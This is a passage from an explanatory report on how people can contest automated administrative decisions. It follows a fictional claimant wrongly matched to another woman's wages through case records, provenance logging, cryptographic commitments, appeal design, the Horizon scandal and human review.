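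The individual scores help answer this objection. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that models disagree in two situations. If the 100 scores run from 0.47 to 0.52 around a threshold of 0.50, the applicant is a borderline case, and her original score would have shown that. If they run from 0.10 to 0.90, the bank's data give little basis for a decision about her, and the bank has a much stronger reason to look for further evidence before it refuses her. A bank should therefore disclose the spread of the scores as well as the split. It should also draw the models at random and without regard to her features, so that nobody can choose models to get the answer they want.

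All this costs money, and each extra model would have to meet the same fairness requirements as the first. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether a decision-maker that cannot support a proper challenge should automate the decision at all. They add that the GDPR arguably gives people a right to see their data, query the model, learn how far equally good models disagree and add evidence. The right to express a point of view fairly directly supports adding evidence. They base the right to the disagreement figures on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on Recital 71, under which organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. That basis is weaker, since recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no rights.

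### When the objection is to the rule

These kinds of evidence do not help someone whose file is accurate but who objects to the rule itself. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) describe a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. If an applicant took parental leave, her data are correct and the bank followed its rule. She needs to argue that parental leave should not count as a break, and if she succeeds, the bank should add an exception.

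To contest a refusal, a loan applicant needs the bank's justification as well as an explanation. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, hold that people will accept automated decisions only if they consider them justified. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for contestability than transparency about how an algorithm works. A loan example in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between explanation and justification. A bank that says "We took your age into account" explains a refusal without justifying it. If the bank says "Our policy requires repayment before retirement", it offers a justification, and the applicant can dispute both the policy and the calculation.

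Henin and Le Métayer (2021) built a formal framework around norms of this sort. People contest a decision by appealing to a norm, the decision-maker has to justify the decision in the same terms, and an interactive tool called Algocate generates evidence for and against. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write out all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength.

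Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of claims that attack or support one another. A program then works out which claims survive. In a position paper, Leofante and colleagues argue that this approach suits contestation because the same network can explain a decision, record an objection and show what has to change. They expect that a complete system would take considerable engineering. In another proposal, Dignum and colleagues describe contestation as a dialogue in which the two sides take turns and the one that runs out of strong arguments loses.

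Novak's dispute about the match needs only five claims.

| Claim | Made by | Role | Result without E | Result with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The benefit stops because earnings of €3,050 exceed €1,400 | Office | The decision | Stands | Falls |
| B. The nurse's wages are Novak's because the names and birth dates match | Office | Supports A | Stands | Falls |
| C. The records describe two women because the addresses are in different towns | Novak | Attacks B | Falls | Stands |
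| D. One of the addresses may be out of date | Office | Attacks C | Stands | Falls |
| E. The population register lists a current resident at each address | Novak | Attacks D | Not yet made | Stands |

A simple method is to accept every claim that nobody has attacked, reject the claims they attack, and repeat, ignoring attacks from rejected claims. Claim E has no attacker, so it is accepted and D is rejected. C then has no remaining attacker, so it is accepted and B is rejected. The decision depends on B, so it is rejected too.

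Without E, Novak loses, even though she is right and the office has offered only a possibility. The office therefore has to specify in advance how strong each kind of argument is. Dignum and colleagues rank bare suppositions lowest and arguments from perceived facts highest. Under that ranking, D is too weak to defeat C, so Novak wins even without the register. But the office could misuse the ranking by entering B as a perceived fact because the wages came from the tax authority's database, even though the program only inferred their link to Novak.

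The office also has to decide who must produce evidence that only one side can obtain. Novak can get a certificate of her address, but probably only an official can look up the nurse's address. The office must also decide what to do when a claim succeeds, such as unlinking the records, paying the arrears or changing the matching rule.

Finally, it needs a list of the kinds of argument it will accept. Dignum and colleagues include appeals to values, norms and similar cases as well as factual errors, and say the list itself should be open to challenge. Novak might make a sixth claim, that the benefit statute requires the office to ask tenants before stopping their rent support. This would attack A directly, and it would succeed even if she and the nurse were the same person. She could not raise it if the office accepted only corrections of fact.

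## What must a system record so that one decision can be reviewed later?

Novak's appeal depends on facts that only the benefits office could have saved. An officer who reviews her case in May might need to know what the payroll file contained on one night in March, which version of the matching program was running, and what its cut-off was. If the office has since updated the program and overwritten the file, nobody can find out, just as some online platforms cannot find the post that a user wants restored. The office should save these facts in a case record, which holds the inputs, system version, rules, output and human actions behind one decision.

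### From the contract to the letter

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took their approach from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and made the decision personally instead of handing it to someone else. The court mostly leaves aside whether the outcome was right. A judge could check the same things in Novak's case without understanding the matching model, by looking at the data the program compared and at what the office did with the result. Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if the people running it keep the records needed for this kind of review.

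Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into twelve steps in four stages. During commissioning, the office would keep its reasons for automating the checks, its assessment of the likely harm, and its contract with the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to hand over information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property. During model building, developers would record where the training data came from, which options they rejected, and the test results. During decision-making, the office would record each run, what staff saw and did, and what followed. During investigation, the last stage, it would record audits and disclosures, including who looked at the records and why.

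The record of use has to capture "what actually occurs". The office's manual may require an officer to check fifty matches a week, but if she opened only twelve, a reviewer needs a log that shows this. Too many logs can overwhelm a reviewer, and an incomplete record can direct suspicion at the wrong part of the process. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the likely reviewers. An office has to decide early what to record, since it cannot go back and log past events.

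Decision provenance is the traceable history of the data and processing steps that led to a decision. It is most useful where several organisations' systems feed one another. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, point out that organisations usually can't track data once it crosses a technical or administrative boundary. Novak's wage figure passes from the school's payroll to the tax authority and then to the benefits office, and it may go further. If the city's childcare service uses the false €3,050 to raise her fees, restoring her benefit won't correct them. A provenance record lists where the figure went, so the benefits office can send the correction to the same places.

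Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture this history. In *disclosed* provenance, programmers write code to record chosen details, such as the score and the rule version, so the record misses anything they did not foresee. In *observed* provenance, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records how data moves regardless of what the application does. That could catch a technician who edited Novak's file directly in the database, but the logs can become enormous. Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need both, along with notes from staff, because software cannot observe what an officer was thinking.

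### A case record for Novak

With invented dates and version numbers, her record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input 1 | Irene Novak's name, birth date and benefit of €620, from her claim file, read 6 March, 02:10 |
| Input 2 | Her school wages of €900, from the tax authority's payroll file, received 5 March, 21:40 |
| Input 3 | Irena Novak's name, birth date and hospital wages of €2,150, from the same payroll file |
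| Model | Matching program, version 4.2, in use since 12 January |
| Rules | Rule set 17: match above 0.90; income limit €1,400 |
| Score | 0.93, so the program links inputs 1 and 3 |
| Output | Earnings of €3,050; benefit stops from the payment due on 15 March |
| Staff actions | None before the stop |
| Notice | Letter posted 9 March, full text attached; reason given: "a change in income" |
| New evidence | Payslips from Novak, received 20 March |
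| Correction | 4 May: a named officer unlinks the records, sets earnings at €900, restores the benefit and pays €1,240 for two missed months |

The record contains copies of the two payroll entries because a link to the tax authority's database would show only what the database holds today. "None" is also worth recording because it is evidence that the decision was solely automated, which Novak needs if she relies on Article 22 of the GDPR. The correction is a new entry beneath the old ones because typing €900 over €3,050 would have erased the evidence that the office's matcher had made a mistake.

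Other organisations can read such a record more easily if it uses a shared vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one in *PROV-DM* (2013). An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a payroll entry or a letter. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. In this vocabulary, Novak's record is a set of links between entities, activities and agents.

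| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Matching run of 6 March (activity) | used | The three inputs (entities) |
| Score of 0.93 (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Matching run |
| Earnings of €3,050 (entity) | wasDerivedFrom | Both payroll entries |
| Matching run | wasAssociatedWith | Matching program 4.2 (agent), with rule set 17 as its plan |
| Matching program | actedOnBehalfOf | Benefits office (agent) |
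| Earnings of €900 (entity) | wasRevisionOf (a kind of derivation) | Earnings of €3,050 |

A *plan* in PROV is what an agent intended to do, so a reviewer can compare rule set 17, the plan in this case, with what happened. PROV also separates the data a run used from the data a result was derived from. The run read thousands of payroll entries that night, but only two contributed to Novak's total, and the derivation links lead a reviewer to those two. Under the standard, an agent that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the office cannot use the record to present the program as the only party involved.

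### Replaying the decision

A good record lets a reviewer run the decision again.

1. The reviewer restores version 4.2 and rule set 17 in a copy of the system that cannot touch real payments. If the model makes random choices, the reviewer also needs the seed. A system that learns from every case needs a saved copy of its state at that moment, since its code alone will not reproduce the result.
2. The reviewer feeds in the three stored inputs.
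3. The reviewer compares each result with the record: a score of 0.93, a match, earnings of €3,050 and a stopped benefit. Suppose the score comes out at 0.86. Then someone may have changed an input or installed an update without logging it, and the office can no longer show how it reached its decision.
4. The reviewer changes the disputed fact, leaves everything else alone and runs the program once more.

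In the last step, the reviewer has to record that the records belong to two women. The total then falls to €900 and the benefit continues, which is enough for a reversal under Freiesleben and colleagues' test for errors in the file. A reviewer could easily enter Novak's true wages of €900 instead, but that would change nothing, because the record already has her wages right and the program would add the nurse's to them again.

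A successful replay can also mislead. When the third step reproduces 0.93 exactly, the office may tell Novak that it has checked her case and found no fault, when it has shown only that the program gives the same output for the same inputs. Replay cannot show that an input was true, that 0.90 is a sensible cut-off, or that the rules follow the statute. It leaves out facts that the program never read, such as the two addresses, and nobody can rerun an officer's judgment. Replay would also succeed if somebody had altered the stored inputs and output to agree with each other.

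### Proving that the rule came first

Novak may suspect such an alteration. Perhaps the cut-off in March was 0.95, and someone lowered it to 0.90 after she complained. The office could have ruled this out with a *cryptographic commitment*, which Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare to a document in a sealed envelope. In a common construction, the office computes

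c = H(r, m)

where m is the file containing the program and its rules, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string. On 12 January, before anyone knows whom the March run will affect, the office publishes c and keeps m and r secret. In May it gives m and r to a tribunal, which computes H(r, m) and checks that the result is c. Nobody can feasibly find another file and number that produce the same string, so a file with a different cut-off would fail the check. Nobody can work backwards from c to the rules either. The random number stops people from guessing, since without it anyone could try every plausible cut-off and see which one fitted.

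The office can also commit separately to its rules, to Novak's inputs and to the result. It can then use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show anyone that those rules applied to those inputs give that result. The public could check that the office had followed its rules in every case without seeing the rules or anybody's wages. Kroll and colleagues accept that these methods can be inefficient.

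An office could publish fifty commitments and later open whichever suited it, so Novak's letter should identify the one that governs her case. The office could also lose r or commit to gibberish. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then punish the office and assume the worst about the missing file. Even an honest commitment proves only that the office fixed the rule in advance. The rule may still be unlawful, and the commitment does not correct the error of counting the nurse's wages as Novak's.

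An agency should also have a reason for keeping its criteria secret. A tax authority that publishes the signs of evasion it looks for will teach evaders what to avoid, but a benefits office gains little by hiding an income limit that claimants need to know.

### When the accuser holds the logs

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Bugs sometimes made it show losses that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew of this danger before the rollout, and that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known of it. The inquiry has left the detailed evidence to later volumes. In practice, the Post Office treated the data as always accurate. It held postmasters, who ran branches under contract, liable for the apparent losses, and from 2000 to 2013 it prosecuted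 many of them and their staff for theft, fraud or false accounting.

The Post Office was the operator of the system, the alleged victim and the prosecutor. Postmasters could print reports in their branches, but they depended on the Post Office to obtain the full audit trail, which Fujitsu held. In 2019, after about 555 claimants had sued, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff had been able to change branch accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, and other organisations have called for a review of this presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025.

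In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), 42 people argued before the Court of Appeal that they could not have had a fair trial and that their prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. The court quashed 39 of the convictions on both grounds (Guildhall Chambers, *The Post Office*, 2024). In a later judgment, *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited*, the court recalled earlier civil findings that the Post Office had failed to investigate concerns about Horizon adequately, to disclose them fully to the people it was prosecuting, or both. According to the inquiry, there were many hundreds of wrongful convictions, and many thousands of people had to answer for losses that never happened. Some went to prison or became bankrupt. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for redress.

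Better logging alone would not have prevented the Horizon prosecutions. Postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon was introduced, but the Post Office, which received the complaints, had an interest in rejecting them. Commitments held by an outsider could have exposed later changes to the accounts, but if a bug had recorded a false figure in the first place, they would have preserved it. Requiring evidence from outside the system offers more useful protection. The Court of Appeal used the term "Horizon case" for a prosecution that depended on Horizon data and had no independent evidence of an actual loss. If the Post Office had needed such evidence before accusing anyone, most of these cases could not have started.

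For Novak's office, the equivalent would be to call the hospital or the tax authority before counting the nurse's wages as Novak's. The office should also send Novak a copy of her case record with the first letter, before any dispute, and an independent body should hold the commitments. Any missing part of the record should count against the office.

### How long to keep the record

Suppose Novak normally has one month to appeal, but the office accepts late appeals for up to a year if there is a good reason. The office can take six months to decide the appeal, and she then has three months to go to court. Her record may therefore be needed for 21 months, and for longer if a court case begins. If the office deleted records after the one-month deadline, it could not answer the late appeals it accepts. The Horizon convictions reached the Court of Appeal in 2021, more than seven years after the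 Post Office stopped bringing such prosecutions.

Singh and colleagues do not say how long to keep the record. A sensible minimum is as long as anyone can still challenge the decision or the office can still use it against the claimant, for example to demand repayment. An appeal or court case should automatically suspend deletion.

Data protection law restricts what organisations can record for later review. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose and forbids organisations to keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Review is a legitimate purpose, but the chance that someone may need a record one day is not enough reason to keep it, because that would justify keeping everything. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that leaks of detailed records can expose vulnerable people, and that such records can attract police or surveillance agencies.

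In Novak's case the nurse has the stronger privacy complaint, since her wages are now in a stranger's file. The office can reduce the conflict by deciding field by field what to keep and what to show Novak. It needs to keep the two payroll entries that produced the total, but not another copy of the whole city's payroll. Novak needs to see that the second employer was a hospital in another town, but not the nurse's street address. Once every route of challenge has closed, the office can delete the names and wages and keep the program versions, the rules and a count of false matches. It should not delete data earlier merely because they are sensitive, since that would let it use data minimisation as an excuse to destroy awkward evidence. A commitment cannot replace the record either, because nobody can check the published string once the file behind it is gone.

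### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A matcher that learned from past matches would probably fall under the Act, but a simple comparison coded by hand might not count as AI.

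These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as decisions about benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Even then, an office could comply and still record too little for Novak's appeal. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks, monitor a system after its sale and supervise its operation. It specifically requires a log of the input data that led to a match only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The six-month minimum is also far shorter than the 21 months in Novak's case, so the office would have to set a longer period itself or find one in national law.

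Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. A European standard, EN 18229-1, is intended to support the Act directly. Its draft covers how to choose which events to log, what users need for monitoring, and what the instructions must contain, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association. Neither standard was finished in June, when Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international one had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

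Standards and frameworks cannot show whether offices keep usable records in practice. Singh and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues did not test their proposed methods in an agency, and Cobbe and colleagues note that many organisations seem poorly prepared to disclose what they hold. Novak's office could check its own records with little effort. Every three months, it could pick 30 old decisions at random, including some near the end of the retention period, and ask someone outside the team to replay them. Even one failure would reveal a gap while there was still time to close it. If all 30 succeeded, the share of decisions that nobody could replay might still be as high as about 10%, so the office should keep running the test and combine the results.

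## How should an appeal channel be built so that people can use it?

The case record helps Novak only if she can get her payslips to someone who will check them against it. Governments have built such channels for decades. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) turns features of Australian administrative law, which regulates officials' decisions, into questions for designers of automated systems. The questions cover who may appeal, what notice and reasons people receive, who reviews the decision and what the reviewer can order. The list is a draft, based on the lead author's legal training and work in government agencies.

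In their other study, Lyons and colleagues analysed Australian submissions and found that most respondents assumed review processes built for human decisions would also work for automated ones. National Australia Bank saw no reason to treat the two differently, and the college of radiologists wanted patients to keep using the existing health complaints bodies. No respondent described how a person would lodge an appeal, not even whether it would be on a screen or by letter. Lyons and colleagues suggest that respondents may have preferred what they already knew.

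The old processes suit Novak's dispute fairly well, since a tribunal can decide whether she works as a nurse, but they are much worse at catching an error that recurs across many cases.

### The notice and the deadline

Under Australian best practice, an agency that is likely to decide against someone tells that person beforehand and lets them respond. The benefits office could do this by sending Novak the nurse's payroll entry before it decides. If it still stops the benefit, its letter should give the matched records, the rule, the date the payment ends, the deadline to appeal, examples of useful evidence, and the name of a free advice service.

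A good letter doesn't help an applicant who never receives it. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed 44 applicants, officials, caseworkers and lawyers about affordable housing near Boston and land deeds near Chennai, India, for *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, but governments are developing them for housing, and people appealing an algorithm's decision would face largely the same obstacles.

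The Boston-area housing staff sent letters by certified mail, which gives the authority proof of delivery but requires somebody to be home to sign. Before refusing applicants over a criminal record, the authority wrote to offer them a chance to object. Few replied, and one manager wondered whether the letters had arrived. Another employee waited a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to a homeless shelter, where people seldom check their mail. She also ran letters through Google Translate for applicants she knew did not speak English, but those she had never met got the standard letter in English. An office can reduce the role of luck by recording claimants' language and preferred means of contact when they first apply, and by texting them that a letter is on its way.

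Applicants to the housing authority generally had ten days to respond. In Novak's case, the office posted its letter on 9 March and received her payslips on 20 March, so a ten-day limit counted from posting would have ended her appeal one day before they arrived. The housing authority had a reason to set a short limit, because a flat stands empty while the authority waits for a reply. That reason doesn't apply to Novak's office, because nobody else is waiting for her housing benefit. The office can allow a month from the day she receives the letter and accept a phone call as the start of an appeal, with documents to follow.

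Late appeals need written rules too. A caseworker told Karusala and colleagues that the housing authority became flexible once a lawyer wrote to explain a missed deadline. An applicant could ask for more time herself, but only if she knew she could. The notice should therefore list the accepted reasons for lateness, such as illness or a letter in a language the claimant cannot read.

### Who may appeal

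Administrative law usually requires *standing*, meaning that the decision must have affected the person who challenges it. Novak has standing. The nurse may too, since the office put her wages in a stranger's file, but she could not complete a form that requires a benefit number. Several Australian submissions proposed letting lawyers, public bodies or other groups act for people who lack the means to challenge a decision themselves. Victoria's information commissioner went further and suggested that people who might be affected in future should also be able to object.

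A wide rule could let a debt adviser file hundreds of identical appeals for a fee, or let a relative open a case that the claimant does not want. Requiring the claimant's signed consent deals with most of this when the dispute concerns one person's benefit. When the objection is to the matching rule, the office could accept a complaint from a tenants' association without a named claimant, because it can examine the rule without opening anybody's file.

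### How evidence gets lost on the way

Disputes over credit reports in the United States show how an appeal channel can accept a person's evidence but lose it before anyone decides. Credit bureaus collect records of loans and payments from lenders and sell reports on individuals. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer who finds a mistake can complain to the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate and must send the lender all the relevant information the consumer provided.

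Suppose Novak lived in Ohio and found the nurse's unpaid car loan on her credit report. She writes two pages explaining that she has never owned a car and that a woman with a similar name and the same birth date lives in another town. She encloses a letter from her employer and a copy of her identity card. The bureau uses a shared electronic system for such disputes, and its staff or software reduce the two pages to a short standard code meaning that the consumer denies the account is hers, perhaps with a line of comment.

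The lender receives the code and identifying details from the bureau's file and compares them with its own records. If the bureau has merged the two women's files, some of those details may be the nurse's. The details match, so the lender confirms the debt, and the bureau tells Novak it has verified the account. Novak had explained why a match on name and birth date proves nothing about her, but the lender responded by matching them again.

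In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported that the large credit bureaus resolved about 15% of disputed items themselves. They referred the rest to lenders and other suppliers of data, generally without the consumer's documents. Since 2013 the bureaus have been able to send these documents through their shared system, but that does not ensure that anyone reads them. In January 2025 the regulator sued Experian, one of the bureaus, alleging among other things that it still failed to convey disputes accurately and accepted lenders' answers uncritically. Experian rejected the allegations.

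Novak's benefits office could lose her evidence in the same way if a clerk has to pick a category for it from a menu. If the clerk files her payslips under "disputes earnings", the next officer will compare them with the school's payroll entry, find €900 in both, and close the case. The category is useful for sending an appeal to the right desk, but the officer who decides the appeal needs the original letter and documents. Novak should also be able to see and correct the summary before anyone acts on it.

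Claimants sometimes leave out the decisive fact because they do not know it matters. A lawyer near Boston told Karusala and colleagues that tenants who risk losing their housing often just apologise and promise it won't happen again. The lawyer would instead present medical evidence and a treatment plan that address the reason for the decision. Another lawyer said that agencies are not supposed to require the phrase "reasonable accommodation", the legal term for adjustments for disabled people, but applicants who omit it may get no help. An office can reduce the advantage of having a lawyer by asking plain questions, such as "Does an illness or disability have anything to do with what happened?"

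Both the person appealing and the office should have proof that the appeal was delivered. Near Chennai, officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application for a land deed, so workers from a local charity told families to keep copies and asked officials to sign and date a copy at each follow-up meeting. An online form can provide similar proof with an automatic receipt that lists every document, and a counter clerk can provide it with a stamped copy.

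### Whether the decision takes effect meanwhile

An appeal that takes two months costs Novak €1,240 before she wins. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because people in need may have nothing to live on while they wait. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because those do not depend on financial need. Novak's benefit does depend on need, so the reasoning in *Goldberg* fits her situation better, although neither ruling binds a European city.

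Suppose 20 of the 400 people matched in a month appeal, and the program matched seven of them wrongly. If the office keeps paying all 20 people €620 a month for two months, the 13 who lose their appeals will have received €16,120 too much, some of which the office can recover. If it stops the payments instead, the other seven will go without €8,680 that the city owed them. The overpayment is larger, but it comes out of a city budget, while the seven households need the missing money for rent.

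Continued payment during an appeal can deter people from appealing. In several US programmes, recipients who keep their benefits during an appeal may have to repay them if they lose, and a cautious person may give up rather than risk the debt. The office could promise not to reclaim payments from anyone who appealed honestly, or let claimants choose between continued payment and back payment if they win. It should also decide quickly, because each extra week adds to the debt a claimant risks or the time they go without payment.

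Suspending online accounts does similar damage. Alajaji (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes clinics, activists and researchers who lost their accounts after posting about reproductive health. Their appeals could take days, weeks or months, during which they could not use those accounts to reach the public. A platform has less reason to leave a post up during an appeal if the post might cause serious harm within hours, so the right default depends on which mistake would be harder to undo.

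### Reasons, remedies and copies of the wrong data

After the review, Novak needs an answer that she can check or challenge. In Australia, a person with standing can ask for a *statement of reasons*, which should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them, and the reasons for the decision. A reply such as "We have reviewed your case and the decision stands" contains none of these. In Novak's case, such a statement might record that she does not work at the hospital, that the officer relied on her payslips and the population register, and that the office has therefore unlinked the records.

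Some systems make a proper statement of reasons impossible. Lyons and colleagues describe a Houston school district that used a private company's statistical method to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union sued because they had too little information to challenge the results, and in 2017 the court sided with them on that point. A reviewer who cannot see how a score was calculated cannot explain a decision to uphold it, which is another reason for the supplier's contract to require disclosure.

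The reviewer's powers matter as much as the reasons. In *merits review*, an official or tribunal reconsiders the facts, law and policy and can make a new decision, so it could restore Novak's benefit. In *judicial review*, a court considers only whether the process was lawful. If it was not, the court sends the case back to the agency, which might run the same program again. Internal review usually comes first because it is cheaper and the office can act at once. But if the office keeps defending its own match, Novak needs a route to someone outside it.

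The office must also correct the copies of the €3,050 figure, such as one the childcare service may have used to set her fees. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. US credit law leaves more to the consumer, who has to know who received her report and ask the bureau to notify them after it deletes an item. She can name anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for employment.

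Once the recipients have been notified, the childcare service must still recalculate the fees and refund the difference, and the benefits office should ask it to confirm that it has done so. The office must also stop the error from returning when the next payroll file arrives. To prevent a similar problem, US law lets a bureau put a deleted item back only if the lender certifies that the item is accurate and complete, and the bureau must then notify the consumer. For Novak, the office could store an instruction never to link these two records again without an officer's approval.

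### Who does not appeal

Many people never reach the first of these steps. In a study published in 2018, Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. According to Lyons and colleagues, 230 of them had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal did not know how, and others expected no response. Those who did appeal often complained of missing instructions, no response, or no contact with a human. People who answer such a survey probably care more than most about moderation, so the near-even split cannot be used to estimate how many users appeal in general.

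Karusala and colleagues found obstacles to appealing that clearer instructions would not remove. A woman from El Salvador had been refused priority for housing near Boston. She did not want to appeal because, as an immigrant, she was grateful to be in the country and afraid of making trouble. A caseworker persuaded her to appeal and she won, but she still did not understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she would not appeal again. Caseworkers also described clients with cognitive impairments who gave the wrong answer at a hearing because they had misunderstood the question.

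Near Chennai, people from the Irula community, a historically marginalised tribal group, feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Travelling to a government office also cost them a day's wages. They were still willing to challenge decisions, usually together, through group letters and sometimes sit-ins. Workers from the charity, who came from the same community, went with them to meetings.

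In both places, someone who knew the system did much of the work of appealing. Karusala and colleagues call this *accompaniment*, a term from community health care for staying with a person until she considers the problem solved. Advice services often lack the money for it. Legal services near Boston focused mostly on people about to lose their homes, which left fewer lawyers for applicants the authority had turned down. Giving people a leaflet with an advice centre's address is therefore a weak substitute for paying the centre to take their cases.

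People who know how to appeal may still get nowhere. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with users who had lost accounts or posts. Transgender users and sex workers in particular faced serious barriers when they tried to recover their accounts through the platforms' own appeals.

Interviews like these can reveal why people don't appeal, but they cannot measure how much less often poor, disabled or foreign-language claimants do so. Novak's office could measure this from its own files. Suppose 12% of the claimants it writes to in the majority language appeal, but only 3% of those who need a translation. The office should then phone a sample of the second group to ask why. The program may match them more accurately, leaving them less to complain about, but the office should not assume so before asking.

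### An experiment with different appeal designs

A better appeal design may not make people feel better treated. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the system was and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved any of these ratings compared with having no appeal.

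What the participants wrote may help explain this. Many argued that the decision was wrong, but they also objected to the purpose of moderation, to automation itself, and to inconsistency across the platform. A form for disputing one decision can do little about those complaints. The result concerns social media, where the stakes are usually lower than whether someone can pay their rent, so it may not apply to benefits.

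It also doesn't show that the appeal designs were useless, since the ratings measure opinions of the system, not whether it corrected mistakes. High satisfaction can mislead too. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) reports another set of experiments, in which control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Novak's office could presumably get good ratings with a friendly appeal form that had no effect. The office should judge the channel by how many wrongly stopped benefits it restores, and how fast.

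### Moving the cost of error onto its victims

Even with a well-built channel, Novak has to work to correct the office's mistake. She has to read the letter, collect the payslips and chase a reply because a program confused her with somebody else. The accounting firm KPMG was among the Australian respondents who objected to this burden, and it wanted organisations to look for harm themselves. Lyons and colleagues agree that appeals should be the last line of defence. They also cite a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group, that governments have pointed to their appeals processes to resist reform.

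Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that many of them appealed one by one, but the automated system did not change. The company changed its process only after the community went to the press. Individual appeals also failed to change Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare records with tax returns. A tribunal cancelled individual debts, sometimes because of faults in the whole system, but the government kept issuing new ones until further litigation forced it to concede that the scheme was unlawful.

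A decision-maker that loses an appeal can correct similar cases without waiting for those people to appeal. An address rule would prevent future mistakes, but the office can also search its case records for past ones. Suppose it has wrongly stopped 84 benefits in three months, and 21 claimants, all with mismatched addresses, have won their appeals. The office finds 54 other matches with mismatched addresses and checks each with a €15 phone call. It finds that 39 are wrong and restores those benefits without the claimants having to write a letter. The search costs €810, or about €21 for each benefit restored.

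The search misses the remaining 24 claimants, whose cases have nothing in common with Novak's that the office can see. One of them may have an employer who reported the wrong wages, and only that claimant knows it. So the office still needs the appeal channel, however diligently it searches. It also has a reason not to search, since every mistake it finds costs money and is embarrassing. A statute or tribunal could therefore require the office, whenever it loses an appeal, to state in writing whether the same fault could affect others and what it did to find them.

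## When does review by a person correct the machine's mistakes?

Suppose an officer at the benefits office receives all of Novak's payslips on time. Whether the officer investigates the match or merely confirms the score depends largely on her working conditions.

### What the reviewer needs

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes European guidance under which the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The reviewer must also assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected by the decision has added.

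Giving people the authority to overrule a system may do little to correct its mistakes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a program that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule the program, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

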